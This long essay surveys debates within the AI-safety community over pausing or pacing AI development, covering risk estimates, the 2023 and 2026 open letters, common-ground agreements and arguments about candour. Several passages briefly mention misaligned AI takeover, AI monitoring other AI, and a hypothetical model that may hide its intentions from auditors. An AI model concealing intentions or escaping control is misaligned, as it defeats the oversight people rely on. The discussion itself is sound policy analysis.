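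Antra is even more pessimistic about governments, and thinks the US Congress has passed hardly any important laws of reasonable quality in 20 years. Even on optimistic assumptions, antra gives good AI regulation only a 50% chance after a serious incident, and expects bad regulation to do lasting damage. Supporters of a treaty can share this low opinion of Congress and still disagree, because they may believe that a clumsy government is less dangerous than an unrestrained race.

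The weight people give to future generations also affects their view of a delay but doesn't fully determine it, since even people who care only about those now alive can reasonably support or oppose one. One reader of Karnofsky's essay was content to miss out on life-extending treatments and die if it meant his children survived.

A newer disagreement, about whether humans should stay in charge, is harder to resolve because it is about values. Antra sees value in futures where life and many kinds of minds survive, even if humans no longer hold power, and finds it abhorrent to treat such futures as worthless. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* uses "handoverism" to mean plans for letting AI systems take charge. Mowshowitz opposes such plans and knows of no plausible alternative except not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, an AI researcher, thinks people can stay in control by using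 trusted AI systems to watch the others, but accepts that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set.

Evidence therefore seems less likely to resolve the argument than Manheim hoped. Even if antra and Mowshowitz agreed on every forecast, they might disagree about which outcome to aim for. But most of the people described here want humans to keep control, and their disagreements probably still come more from different predictions than from different values.

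### Similar risks, opposite policies

Alexander and Amodei have given fairly similar estimates of the danger. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Alexander put the chance of doom at about 20% that year and 25% in 2026. They define the disaster slightly differently, but their numbers are much too close to explain why Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause while Amodei calls pausing infeasible and undesirable.

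Alexander thinks governments would risk little by trying to agree on a pause. He wrote in 2023 that they could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did too, so "China will never agree" is no reason not to start. Amodei worries more that a pause would let an authoritarian country build AI first, and he is more confident that careful developers can reduce the risk while they keep building. If negotiations failed, though, their positions would be quite close, because Alexander would then want safety-minded companies to keep their lead.

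A simple calculation shows how people can agree about the present risk but reach opposite conclusions. Let P be the risk of catastrophe if nobody tries to pause. Let L be the risk after a pause that holds, and F the risk after an attempt that fails. Trying lowers the overall risk if the chance of success is above

(F − P) / (F − L).

The figures below are invented and don't represent anyone's actual estimates.

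| | Failed attempts do little harm | Failed attempts do great harm | Pessimist about the present path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at the present pace (P) | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| Risk if the pause holds (L) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Risk if the attempt fails (F) | 28% | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of success needed | 17% | 75% | 20% |
| Overall risk if the chance of success is 40% | 21% | 32% | 70% |

The first two people both start with a 25% risk. If they also agree that a pause has a 40% chance of holding, the first should campaign for it and the second should oppose it. They would make little progress by arguing about the 25%. It would be more useful to discuss what a failed pause would look like, because a treaty that nobody signs is much less dangerous than one that collapses after several years of secret research.

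The third column shows why pessimism about the alternative makes betting on good regulation more attractive. A pessimist has less to lose if the bet fails. In the conversation, antra went further and said the bet is rational only for someone very pessimistic about the alternative. That is too strong, since the first person isn't especially pessimistic.

### What surveys can tell us

The available surveys are a poor guide to how many people hold each view, because they are old and don't match the positions very well. The largest is a late 2023 survey by AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Among the 2,704 who answered a question about the long-term effects of human-level AI, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

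The survey also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one, and 27% the current speed. Only about 5% chose "much slower", so few wanted anything like a long pause. The question was about preferred speed rather than policy, so someone who answered "somewhat slower" may still have opposed every actual proposal for slowing down.

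The best evidence about specialists in AI safety comes from McLean's interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Three advocated slowing AI down in some way, to give the world more time to prepare. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, three said campaigning for a pause was a bad idea, and one spoke in favour of pausing. McLean asked open questions and let people choose what to talk about, so others may have had opinions they didn't mention.

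The specialists interviewed also seem to have disagreed about the risks as well as policy. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, but two explicitly rejected its assumptions. Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme inequality becoming permanent. Seven people wanted regulation, while two said they weren't enthusiastic about it.

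McLean chose interviewees partly for variety and couldn't interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so these numbers can't be read as percentages of the field. They do show that working on AI safety didn't imply supporting a pause. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, and several prominent people have changed their minds since then. A new survey would be more useful if it asked about particular proposals, such as a treaty that includes China or Amodei's waiting period.

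Six of McLean's interviewees thought the field should communicate better with outsiders, but they disagreed about how. Four thought some people pushed views that were too extreme or strange. Ben Cottier wanted people to show more empathy and look for compromises, because polarisation leads to less action. Krueger thought the field was too afraid to say things like "AI might take over", which he considered a good way to get attention and explain the concern clearly.

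## The case for building on common ground

A safety advocate who takes Cottier's advice opens a conversation with an engineer by discussing things they both already want, such as better tests and tighter security. They can discuss a pause later, or not at all. Defenders of this approach argue that the safety community might lose the help of the people who build AI if it attacks them, and that people who disagree about the danger can often still agree on what to do next.

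### Staying friends with AI companies

Scott Alexander warned about losing that help in an August 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, also known as *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He imagined a world in which oil companies and environmentalists considered themselves one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. The AI safety movement already had that kind of relationship with AI companies, and his readers kept asking why it wasn't more hostile to them.

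Alexander answered partly that the movement had helped create those companies. He said most of the $580 million Anthropic had raised came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed its promises about safety. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that took the criticism seriously. He also asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to reach it in 2044. He had made up the dates, and he acknowledged that a thirty-year gap might change the answer.

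He also listed what the safety community stood to lose by turning against the AI companies. The companies employed good safety teams and gave them the newest models. They were also willing to discuss interim measures, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results. Most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, but they might come to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, which would make recruiting harder. Alexander thought the case for turning against the companies was "pretty slim".

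Safety and capabilities researchers are also friendly for a philosophical reason. According to AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, both think humanity should aim for a technological utopia in the long run. Environmentalists and oil companies share no such goal. An advocate who wants that utopia too can tell an engineer so before discussing risk.

Alexander was predicting how companies and researchers would react, and the events of 2023 partly tested his prediction. Two months after the call for a pause, leaders of three big AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk, so the call evidently didn't end the relationship. In AI Impacts' survey later that year, many researchers liked the idea of slower progress. But they might still have resented a campaign against their employers, and an open letter is much milder than the hostility Alexander had in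 mind. So his argument gives good reason not to treat engineers as enemies, but less reason to avoid asking them to slow down.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People who disagree deeply can still act together if they agree on a particular decision, even when they don't agree on the principles behind it. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, two judges may both order a factory to pay for polluting a river, one because she thinks the pollution violated the neighbours' rights and the other because he wants to give factories a reason to be careful.

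In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, where people worried about present harms often disagreed with people worried about more advanced systems. Both groups could support norms of caution about publishing research that others might misuse, some because of criminals and disinformation, and others because of the long-term danger of developing advanced AI in the open. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that this kind of agreement made possible.

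Stix and Maas also give three examples from the history of technology. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed missile defences helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By contrast, Stix and Maas think nanotechnology researchers, who quarrelled in public in 2003, missed a chance to influence policy.

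These examples are suggestive, but nobody knows whether nanotechnology policy would have gone better without the quarrel. The two successes also involved more than avoiding arguments. The biologists had already suspended some of their own experiments, and the opponents of missile defence agreed on a specific policy.

An engineer may also deny that the problem is urgent. Stix and Maas acknowledge that recommending an incompletely theorized agreement assumes urgency. Someone who expects dangerous AI in fifty years might reasonably want to use some of that time to argue about the reasons first.

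### The wording of the July 2026 letter

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter from employees of frontier companies, eventually had 1,386 signatures. Its wording let people sign without settling several questions they disagreed on.

| Wording | What signatories could leave undecided |
|---|---|
| A better future is possible, "but that outcome is not guaranteed" | How likely a catastrophe is |
| Society "may need the option to buy time" | Whether the world needs a slowdown now, later or never |
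| "address emerging risks" | Whether the main risk is escaped test models or human extinction |
| Companies and countries face pressure "not to unilaterally slow" | Whether their own employer should stop alone |
| "technical and governance tools" | Which tools, and how much power governments would get |
| "deliberately pace" | How fast AI should develop |
| "automated AI development" | Whether to slow AI that doesn't help to build other AI |

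The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. An OpenAI colleague who posts as viemccoy is against stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. These people could hardly have signed the same letter if it had said when to slow down and for how long.

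A simple calculation shows why they could all support having the option. Suppose developing the tools takes 1 unit of resources, and having them ready saves 50 units if a slowdown turns out to be necessary. Anyone who puts the chance of that above 2% should want the tools, so people at 5% and at 80% could both support developing them. If governments might misuse the tools, and this adds an average loss of 10 units, the chance has to be above 22%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the agreement could break down over distrust of governments even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

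The letter was less representative of employees than its famous signatories might suggest. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and many people who agreed with the letter may not have signed it. The letter shows that a compromise can attract important people with different views, but it is weak evidence of what most engineers think.

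Nate Soares went through the statement clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would close it immediately. He also saw little use for "security measures" against self-improving machines. He would have preferred the statement to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi also preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. Soares was still glad that the statement existed.

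Some people were suspicious of the letter despite its careful wording. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that critics asked why China would wait, accused the companies of trying to keep out competitors, and pointed out that the signatories' employers could simply stop. Two days later, Robert O'Callahan, one of the signatories, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. His account is some evidence against the charge of bad faith, at least for ordinary employees. It doesn't answer the complaint that the companies could stop, an issue the letter avoided by asking the government to act.

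### A joint text by rival forecasters

In April 2025 two groups published very different predictions about AI. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, predicted that AI systems would take over AI research and then improve extremely quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicted gradual change, like the change that followed electricity or the internet.

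In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explained why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic", because the project expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

But in July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where participants tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. Carlini then drafted a joint text, which both groups revised until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

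Both groups think that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They don't want current systems to control anything critical, from data centres to nuclear weapons. They think developers should have to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors should test models during and after training. They also want governments to watch for rapid improvements that a company keeps secret.

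The text also records where its authors still disagree. Kapoor and Narayanan think other safeguards can provide much of the protection needed if alignment fails. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker systems but expects those safeguards to fail against much more capable ones. The text is a better model for conversation than the July letter because each side can see what the other has and hasn't accepted. It was probably also easier to write, since only six people had to approve it and none of them was committing a company to anything. None of its eleven points is a call for a slowdown.

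The agreement about dates didn't last long. The text says that AI able to do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper, will probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", with median forecasts between 2030 and 2035. A year later, Kokotajlo's baseline had moved to 2027. Stix and Maas had warned that incompletely theorized agreements can be brittle because people don't examine the assumptions behind them. The recommendation to audit models has held up better, since an earlier date makes audits more urgent.

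### Allies outside the companies

Safety advocates can also look for common ground with people who want to regulate AI for other reasons. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) described a feud between "doomers", who fear existential catastrophe, and "ethicists", who emphasise present harms such as surveillance and bad working conditions. While the two groups fought, technology companies and investors were persuading politicians not to regulate AI.

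Arnold and Toner proposed policies that each side could support for its own reasons. Governments would hire more AI experts and pay for better ways to measure what AI systems can do. Independent auditors would check developers' products and practices, and a public body would supervise the auditors, as one already does in the United States for the firms that audit public companies. A public system would track AI incidents, companies would disclose more about high-stakes models, and the law would make clear who is liable for harm.

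Most of these policies wouldn't slow AI down much, but better measurement and incident reports would help governments notice when to trigger a conditional pause.

This coalition is in some tension with the friendship Alexander wanted to preserve. In 2022 he considered two strategies for safety advocates. They could ally with unions, civil libertarians and campaigners for fairer algorithms in a broad movement to slow AI, or they could help the biggest companies write rules that kept smaller competitors out. The movement's members would probably hate those rules, and Arnold and Toner wanted a coalition to counter the industry's lobbying. Advocates can still find allies among engineers, who don't necessarily share their employers' views on regulation.

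### When a compromise commits nobody

The main danger of this approach is that people agree on a text that none of them will act on. Stix and Maas worried about vague principles such as "responsible AI development", which give the appearance of agreement but don't specify what anyone should do. They thought people might then stop discussing their differences without getting a policy in return.

The March 2023 letter failed in almost the opposite way. It demanded something fairly specific, a six-month pause, but Alexander concluded after that autumn's debate that it was "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it". Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so even a successful pause might have changed nothing. And because the letter asked for "at least" six months, people who wanted an indefinite halt could sign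 it alongside people who wanted half a year.

Alexander's verdict seems a little harsh. The letter made it much easier to talk about slowing AI, which many signatories may have wanted more than the pause itself. But it was a misleading guide to policy, because a government that granted the request would have found that many of the people behind it wanted something else.

The 2026 letter can more fairly claim support for what it asks, because its signatories generally do want the tools. But people have interpreted its word "pace" differently. On the day the letter was published, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. The Decoder wrote that they were asking for the ability to brake if necessary. In August, Bernie Sanders described the letter as a call for a "pause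 button" and demanded that the companies pause immediately.

Supporters also used the word "pacing" in different ways. In a post by thezvi on the quarrel, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth says a pause means stepping on the brakes, whereas pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Dean Ball, who signed the letter and works at OpenAI, meant a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Suppose automated research would otherwise make progress ten times as fast as now. Ball might be happy with three times the present speed, while a signatory who wanted a ban would allow no progress at all. If a company promised to "pace" its research and then doubled its speed, the two would disagree about whether it had kept its promise.

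### Tools before goals

The best reply to this objection is that people can make useful preparations before they agree on a speed. Reliable inspections of data centres might take years to develop, and they would help enforce either a mild limit or a complete halt. If work on them began only after everyone agreed about the danger, they might arrive too late. Better measurements could also help settle the argument. The collaborators on the joint text in Asterisk are working on ways to tell early whether the world is heading towards *AI 2027* or towards normal technology.

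This reply is mostly right, but the tools people need depend partly on what they intend to do with them. Inspections good enough to enforce a ban on large training runs wouldn't be enough to hold progress to three times its present speed, because that would also require a shared measure of progress. An agreement on tools therefore postpones only part of the argument about goals. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a year will also find such an agreement less valuable than someone who expects one in ten years.

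Some proposals start from even more general aims. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to turn polarised debates towards concrete strategies. They argue that humanity needs to develop a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and that it needs enough stability between rivals to do so. Almost everyone can accept these two aims, including people who want to race to superintelligence and people who want to ban it, so agreeing on them doesn't settle which strategy to choose.

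Asking both sides about the same case is a good way to check whether they really agree. Suppose a company has just trained a model that is much better at AI research than its predecessor, and independent auditors can't rule out that the model hides its intentions. May the company use this model to build the next one? If two people both say no, they agree about this case, even if one is worried about extinction and the other about hackers. If one wants a 90-day wait and the other wants a permanent stop, they can claim agreement only on the first 90 days. If one of them would let the company go ahead, they mean different things by "responsible pacing," even if both say they support it.

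The same check works in an ordinary conversation. When an engineer says that safety testing is important, an advocate of a slowdown can ask what should happen when a model fails a test. If the engineer says the company should hold the model back until it passes, they support a conditional pause, though they may never have called it that. If the engineer says the company should publish the result and release the model anyway, the advocate has an ally for better testing but shouldn't count on the engineer's support for a slowdown.

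## The case for stating the disagreement openly

Suppose an advocate wants companies to stop training frontier models altogether. She asks an engineer what should happen when a model fails a test, and he asks what she thinks. She could say that she wants training to stop, or she could say that a company should hold back any model that fails, which she also believes. The second answer keeps the conversation friendly, but he will probably conclude that better testing would satisfy her.

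Some people in the existential-risk community think that she should give the first answer and that the community should publicly admit it is split over slowing AI.

### The charge of cowardice

The angriest version of this view is *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which Connor Leahy and Gabe published in October 2023. Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe had discussed moratoriums with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They kept meeting people who thought it would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence stopped, but who considered this infeasible and so campaigned for something milder. These people avoided outright lies, but kept quiet about wanting a stop because they feared that sounding extreme would damage their credibility. Leahy and Gabe answered that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.

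Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a kind of conditional promise that Anthropic had recently published. They thought many people praised these policies loudly while privately believing that all progress should already have stopped. They accused Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the policies, of "the loudest silence". A reader pointed out that Christiano had stated his view that same day. Christiano thought a long, well-enforced global pause, including a halt to making some kinds of chips, could reduce the risk significantly if the world united behind it. But the world had not, and he thought a pause on training in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects.

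Christiano's statement shows how easily someone can support a moderate policy without hiding a preference for a stronger one. Another reader made the same point using the minimum wage as an example. A campaigner who wants $20 an hour can honestly ask for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided she doesn't pretend that $15 is all she wants.

A third reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams actually believed that progress should stop and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying, which is what Leahy and Gabe wanted them to announce. The assumption that they did is the weakest part of the post. Few of the specialists McLean interviewed around that time wanted a slowdown, so many of the people who said nothing about stopping AI probably weren't hiding a belief that it should be stopped.

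### Lying, withholding, emphasis and speaking for oneself

Readers also objected to the word "lying". *On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the post's authors, complains about a critic who cited the courtroom oath. The critic argued that leaving something out isn't lying, because witnesses swear to tell the whole truth as well as the truth. The critic seems right about the word, but the oath also shows that people sometimes owe each other more than not lying.

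The advocate would be lying if she told the engineer that she did not want to slow down his work, because she would be saying something she believes to be false.

Withholding means leaving out something the listener would want to know. One of Leahy and Gabe's readers cited Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 as an example. A senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs too. When another witness complained that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, Altman replied that it was causing "significant harm to the world". If his worst fear was still extinction, he withheld it from people who had asked.

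Choosing what to emphasize is harder to avoid. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out that people who say only true things still tend to pick the ones that make them look good. The July 2026 letter is a fairly innocent example. Mowshowitz praised its drafters for not spelling out the full existential threat. Signatories who feared extinction misled nobody, because they could state that fear in the comments beside their names.

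People can state a disagreement openly without claiming to represent a group. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) listed opinions that set her apart from people she knew, so they are clearly her own views rather than the community's official position. She thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than the danger of stopping it too much. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long and that involving the public is unlikely to be very dangerous.

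An advocate who emphasizes only some of his views is withholding the rest if the listener asks about them directly or would act differently if he knew them. For example, an engineer asks directly when he asks what the advocate ultimately wants.

### What discovery costs

The honesty argument can be set out in four premises.

1. The engineer would want to know that the advocate favours a halt before he decides whether to work with her.
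2. If she leaves it out, he will assume that her aims are milder.
3. He will probably find out.
4. He will trust her less after finding out than if she had told him at the start.

Whether the first premise holds depends on what she wants from him. He would certainly want to know her views on a halt if she is asking him to design a test that regulators could use to block his company's next training run, but they hardly matter if she is reporting a security flaw that any company would want to fix. The third premise is close to certain for a well-known campaigner, and likely for anyone who has signed an open letter.

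The practical case rests on the third and fourth premises. Suppose the advocate hopes to work with 100 engineers on safety tests. If she states her aim at the start, 15 refuse. If she hides it, all 100 agree, but 50 leave if they discover it. Hiding her aim loses more engineers on average when the chance of discovery is above 30%. These numbers are invented. If 60 engineers instead refused at the start, hiding her aim would keep more engineers than stating it, even if discovery were certain.

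Leahy and Gabe would want her to tell the truth even then. They say people should be honest about grave matters even when honesty seems to increase the chance of doom. They add that this appearance is often misleading, because each lie harms potential allies and makes lying more acceptable to others. This practical argument can persuade someone who doesn't accept the moral rule, but it is much stronger for public campaigners than for a private person whose opinions nobody will look up.

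### Views that nobody hears

The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification". If many people do this, each takes the others' silence as a sign that few agree, and stays silent too. He used this idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

Something similar could happen in an AI company. Suppose seven engineers on a team of ten privately want a slowdown, but most will say so only after hearing a certain number of colleagues say it.

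| Colleagues each of the seven must hear first | How many speak up |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 |

The three teams have the same private opinions, but an outsider would think that the first strongly favoured a slowdown and the third had no interest in one. If one person in the third team spoke first, all seven would state their view. This is the information argument for candour, which assumes that many people share the view, hide it because they think it is rare or risky to express, and would speak up if they heard others do so. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant called OliviaJ thought Leahy and Gabe's talk of lying and cowardice was off, but agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else.

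Several events of 2026 fit this argument. Gold reported that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on the July letter that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed within a weekend. In *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch, 2026), an NPR host wondered whether everyone had been waiting for one person to say it first.

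That may be part of the explanation, but Altman hadn't waited for Amodei. He had said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The attack on Hugging Face had also given everyone a new reason to worry. It is hard to tell from outside whether people are changing their minds or revealing what they already thought.

Surveys help show what researchers think because respondents don't have to tell their colleagues their answers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Many researchers therefore share the concerns of an engineer who is worried but keeps quiet. Fewer may agree with an engineer who wants a long halt, since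 only about 5% of researchers in a 2023 survey wanted AI progress to be much slower.

There may be more support for a halt inside the leading companies now. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) repeats an earlier report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. If these employees tell journalists but not their colleagues, the colleagues can't easily know how many agree. Speaking openly might also show that few do, and anyone who uses the information argument has to accept that risk.

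### When a compromise looks like the limit

The policy argument is that people who want a stop make one harder to achieve when they publicly support only a weaker measure. Lawmakers judge whether a demand is reasonable partly by who makes it. If most safety advocates present the weaker measure as the community's position, lawmakers will conclude that only a fringe wants more. The advocates then take the difficulty of achieving a stop as proof that they were right not to ask for one.

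Leahy and Gabe said this had happened to them. People often told them they were a minority in the safety community. The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, had described its version of responsible scaling as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They also complained that Amodei had used such policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

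The Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided in May 2024 to stop worrying about looking extreme. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI announced that its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It gave three reasons for saying so bluntly:

- Many organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but diluted the message in public.
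- Audiences were tired of politics as usual and knew when somebody was manipulating them.
- Nothing milder would motivate governments to take such drastic measures.

The claim about private agreement is hard to check, and people may exaggerate their agreement in front of MIRI's staff. The third reason is the most important. Policymakers usually compromise, and MIRI feared that they would whittle any ordinary safety bill down to nothing unless they understood why it mattered. But MIRI also asked governments and companies for something more modest, to prepare an "off-switch" so they could shut down AI development later if they chose. That is close to the request in the July letter, and MIRI could make it without hiding its larger aim.

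In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025), MIRI's president, applied the argument to SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction and the need for strong rules. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it hadn't been frank enough. He thought prominent politicians saw AI regulation as protecting big companies or helping China, and that it looked suspicious to respond to a threat to everyone's life with annual reports.

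Soares admitted that the veto fitted both explanations, but later events make his own explanation look less convincing. By December 2026 Amodei had warned publicly about losing control of AI and asked for much stronger rules. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, still called his plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Speaking plainly about the danger evidently doesn't remove the suspicion of someone who runs an AI company.

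The policy argument is still right that lawmakers need to know what the safety community wants. A government that introduces annual reporting thinking the safety community wants nothing more has been misled. This doesn't settle whether hearing the stronger demand would make the government more willing to act, a question researchers have studied in other movements.

### Would you pause if everyone did?

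Many statements about pausing AI mix what the speaker wants with what they think is possible. Alexander has therefore asked company leaders to say whether they would want a pause that included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz repeated the request in December 2026 after Amodei rejected a pause in his second essay.

Amodei's fear that an authoritarian country would build powerful AI first is an objection to pausing only if that country continues. His other objections, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would also apply to a universal pause. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would oppose a universal pause, and would like him to say so and defend that position using only those two objections. Hassabis, by contrast, has reportedly said he would pause if everyone else did.

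An advocate for a pause can usefully ask an engineer the same question. In November, Mowshowitz advised asking people first whether they would ideally want a pause, and only then how to do it. If the engineer would welcome a universal pause but thinks China would cheat, the advocate can talk about inspections. If he would oppose a pause even with perfect inspections, talking about chips would waste his time, and she should instead ask what he thinks the world would lose by pausing.

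It is easy to say yes to this question because nobody has to act on the answer. A yes also leaves open who the relevant parties are. Advocates should in turn say whether they would still want an American pause if China refused to join. Many engineers assume they would, but a lot of advocates would not.

### Can candour survive a conversation with an engineer?

One objection to candour is that it will drive engineers away. Alexander worried in 2022 about losing friends at the AI companies, and MIRI acknowledged that its approach might lead people to discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term. MIRI's main audience was policymakers, and it didn't expect to convince most recognised AI experts.

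Soares offers some evidence that people react better to blunt warnings than advocates fear. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest warning anyone gave was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their blunt book, and five praised it strongly.

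This evidence is much more encouraging about officials than about engineers. Soares says most people who worked in AI declined to comment on the book. They may have had professional reasons, but their silence doesn't show that bluntness works on them.

How advocates state the disagreement probably matters a great deal. Soares distinguishes courage from rudeness. He recommends naming the real worry, telling listeners that they don't have to agree, and offering to work together where interests overlap. He would approve of engineers who say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that they are trying to build it because they think they will do it better than the next person. He disapproves of people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone but mention only the risk of terrorists making bioweapons.

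One reader noticed that Soares's good examples mostly begin with what the speaker thinks, which leaves the listener free to disagree. Another found it annoying when people treat a contentious claim as obvious, and preferred to signal which parts might be hard to accept. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend something was obvious when they thought it wasn't. A third reader thought people should plainly state whatever position they hold, which could be just that the danger is real and society should do more about it. People who don't want a pause can follow this advice too.

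Holly Elmore is much harsher. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she criticised several respected members of the safety community by name and said that nobody could be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Shapira asked whether this would alienate people for little benefit. It probably would alienate an Anthropic engineer. Elmore may think the public pressure is worth that, but the honesty argument doesn't require such harshness, since an advocate can tell an engineer that his company should stop without calling him a sellout.

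Candour can also encourage critics to be candid. In the online discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one critic thanked MIRI for being straightforward, then said bluntly that Yudkowsky lacked a good record of predicting AI progress. That is only one reaction, but it gave MIRI a specific criticism to answer. MIRI also said it wanted technical audiences to hold it to a high standard. An engineer might be glad to learn that even MIRI thinks it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI, and objects only to building it before anyone knows how to do so safely.

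### If opponents exploit the split

The safety community can't hide its disagreement now. Alexander and thezvi argued in public in November 2026 over whether one company should stop alone, although both favour a global pause. Opponents can easily reply that they needn't listen until the community makes up its mind, and lawmakers looking for an excuse to do nothing could say the same. Advocates can at least state what they agree on as well as where they differ, as the rival forecasters did in their joint text for Asterisk.

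If people who disagree pretend to be united, they would also be held responsible for each other's predictions. Mowshowitz warned in November that if 2027 turned out fairly normal, some people would treat all concern about AI as discredited. He thinks forecasters who gave a real chance of catastrophe should lose only a little credibility then. He compares them to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were almost certain that Hillary Clinton would win. If she had won, he thinks Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. People who state their own probabilities will find this easier to explain than people who endorsed a single alarming forecast to appear united.

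### Attacks on effective altruism

Stating one's beliefs openly can reveal that one belongs to an unpopular movement. Mowshowitz describes the wave of resignations and public warnings in autumn 2026 as a "preference cascade", in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. In October he wrote that opponents were trying to stop the cascade mainly with personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety, and especially on effective altruists. He is on the side under attack and doesn't show that anyone coordinated the attacks, but such attacks were easy to find. Hot Air, an American conservative site, argued after Amodei's second essay that the effective altruism movement had so many ties to Anthropic that the proposed independent auditors would really be the company's associates.

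Alexander responds to the broader charge of a corporate plot by arguing that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the claim that the fear is fake. It doesn't settle whether a particular auditor is independent, which is a fair question about any auditor.

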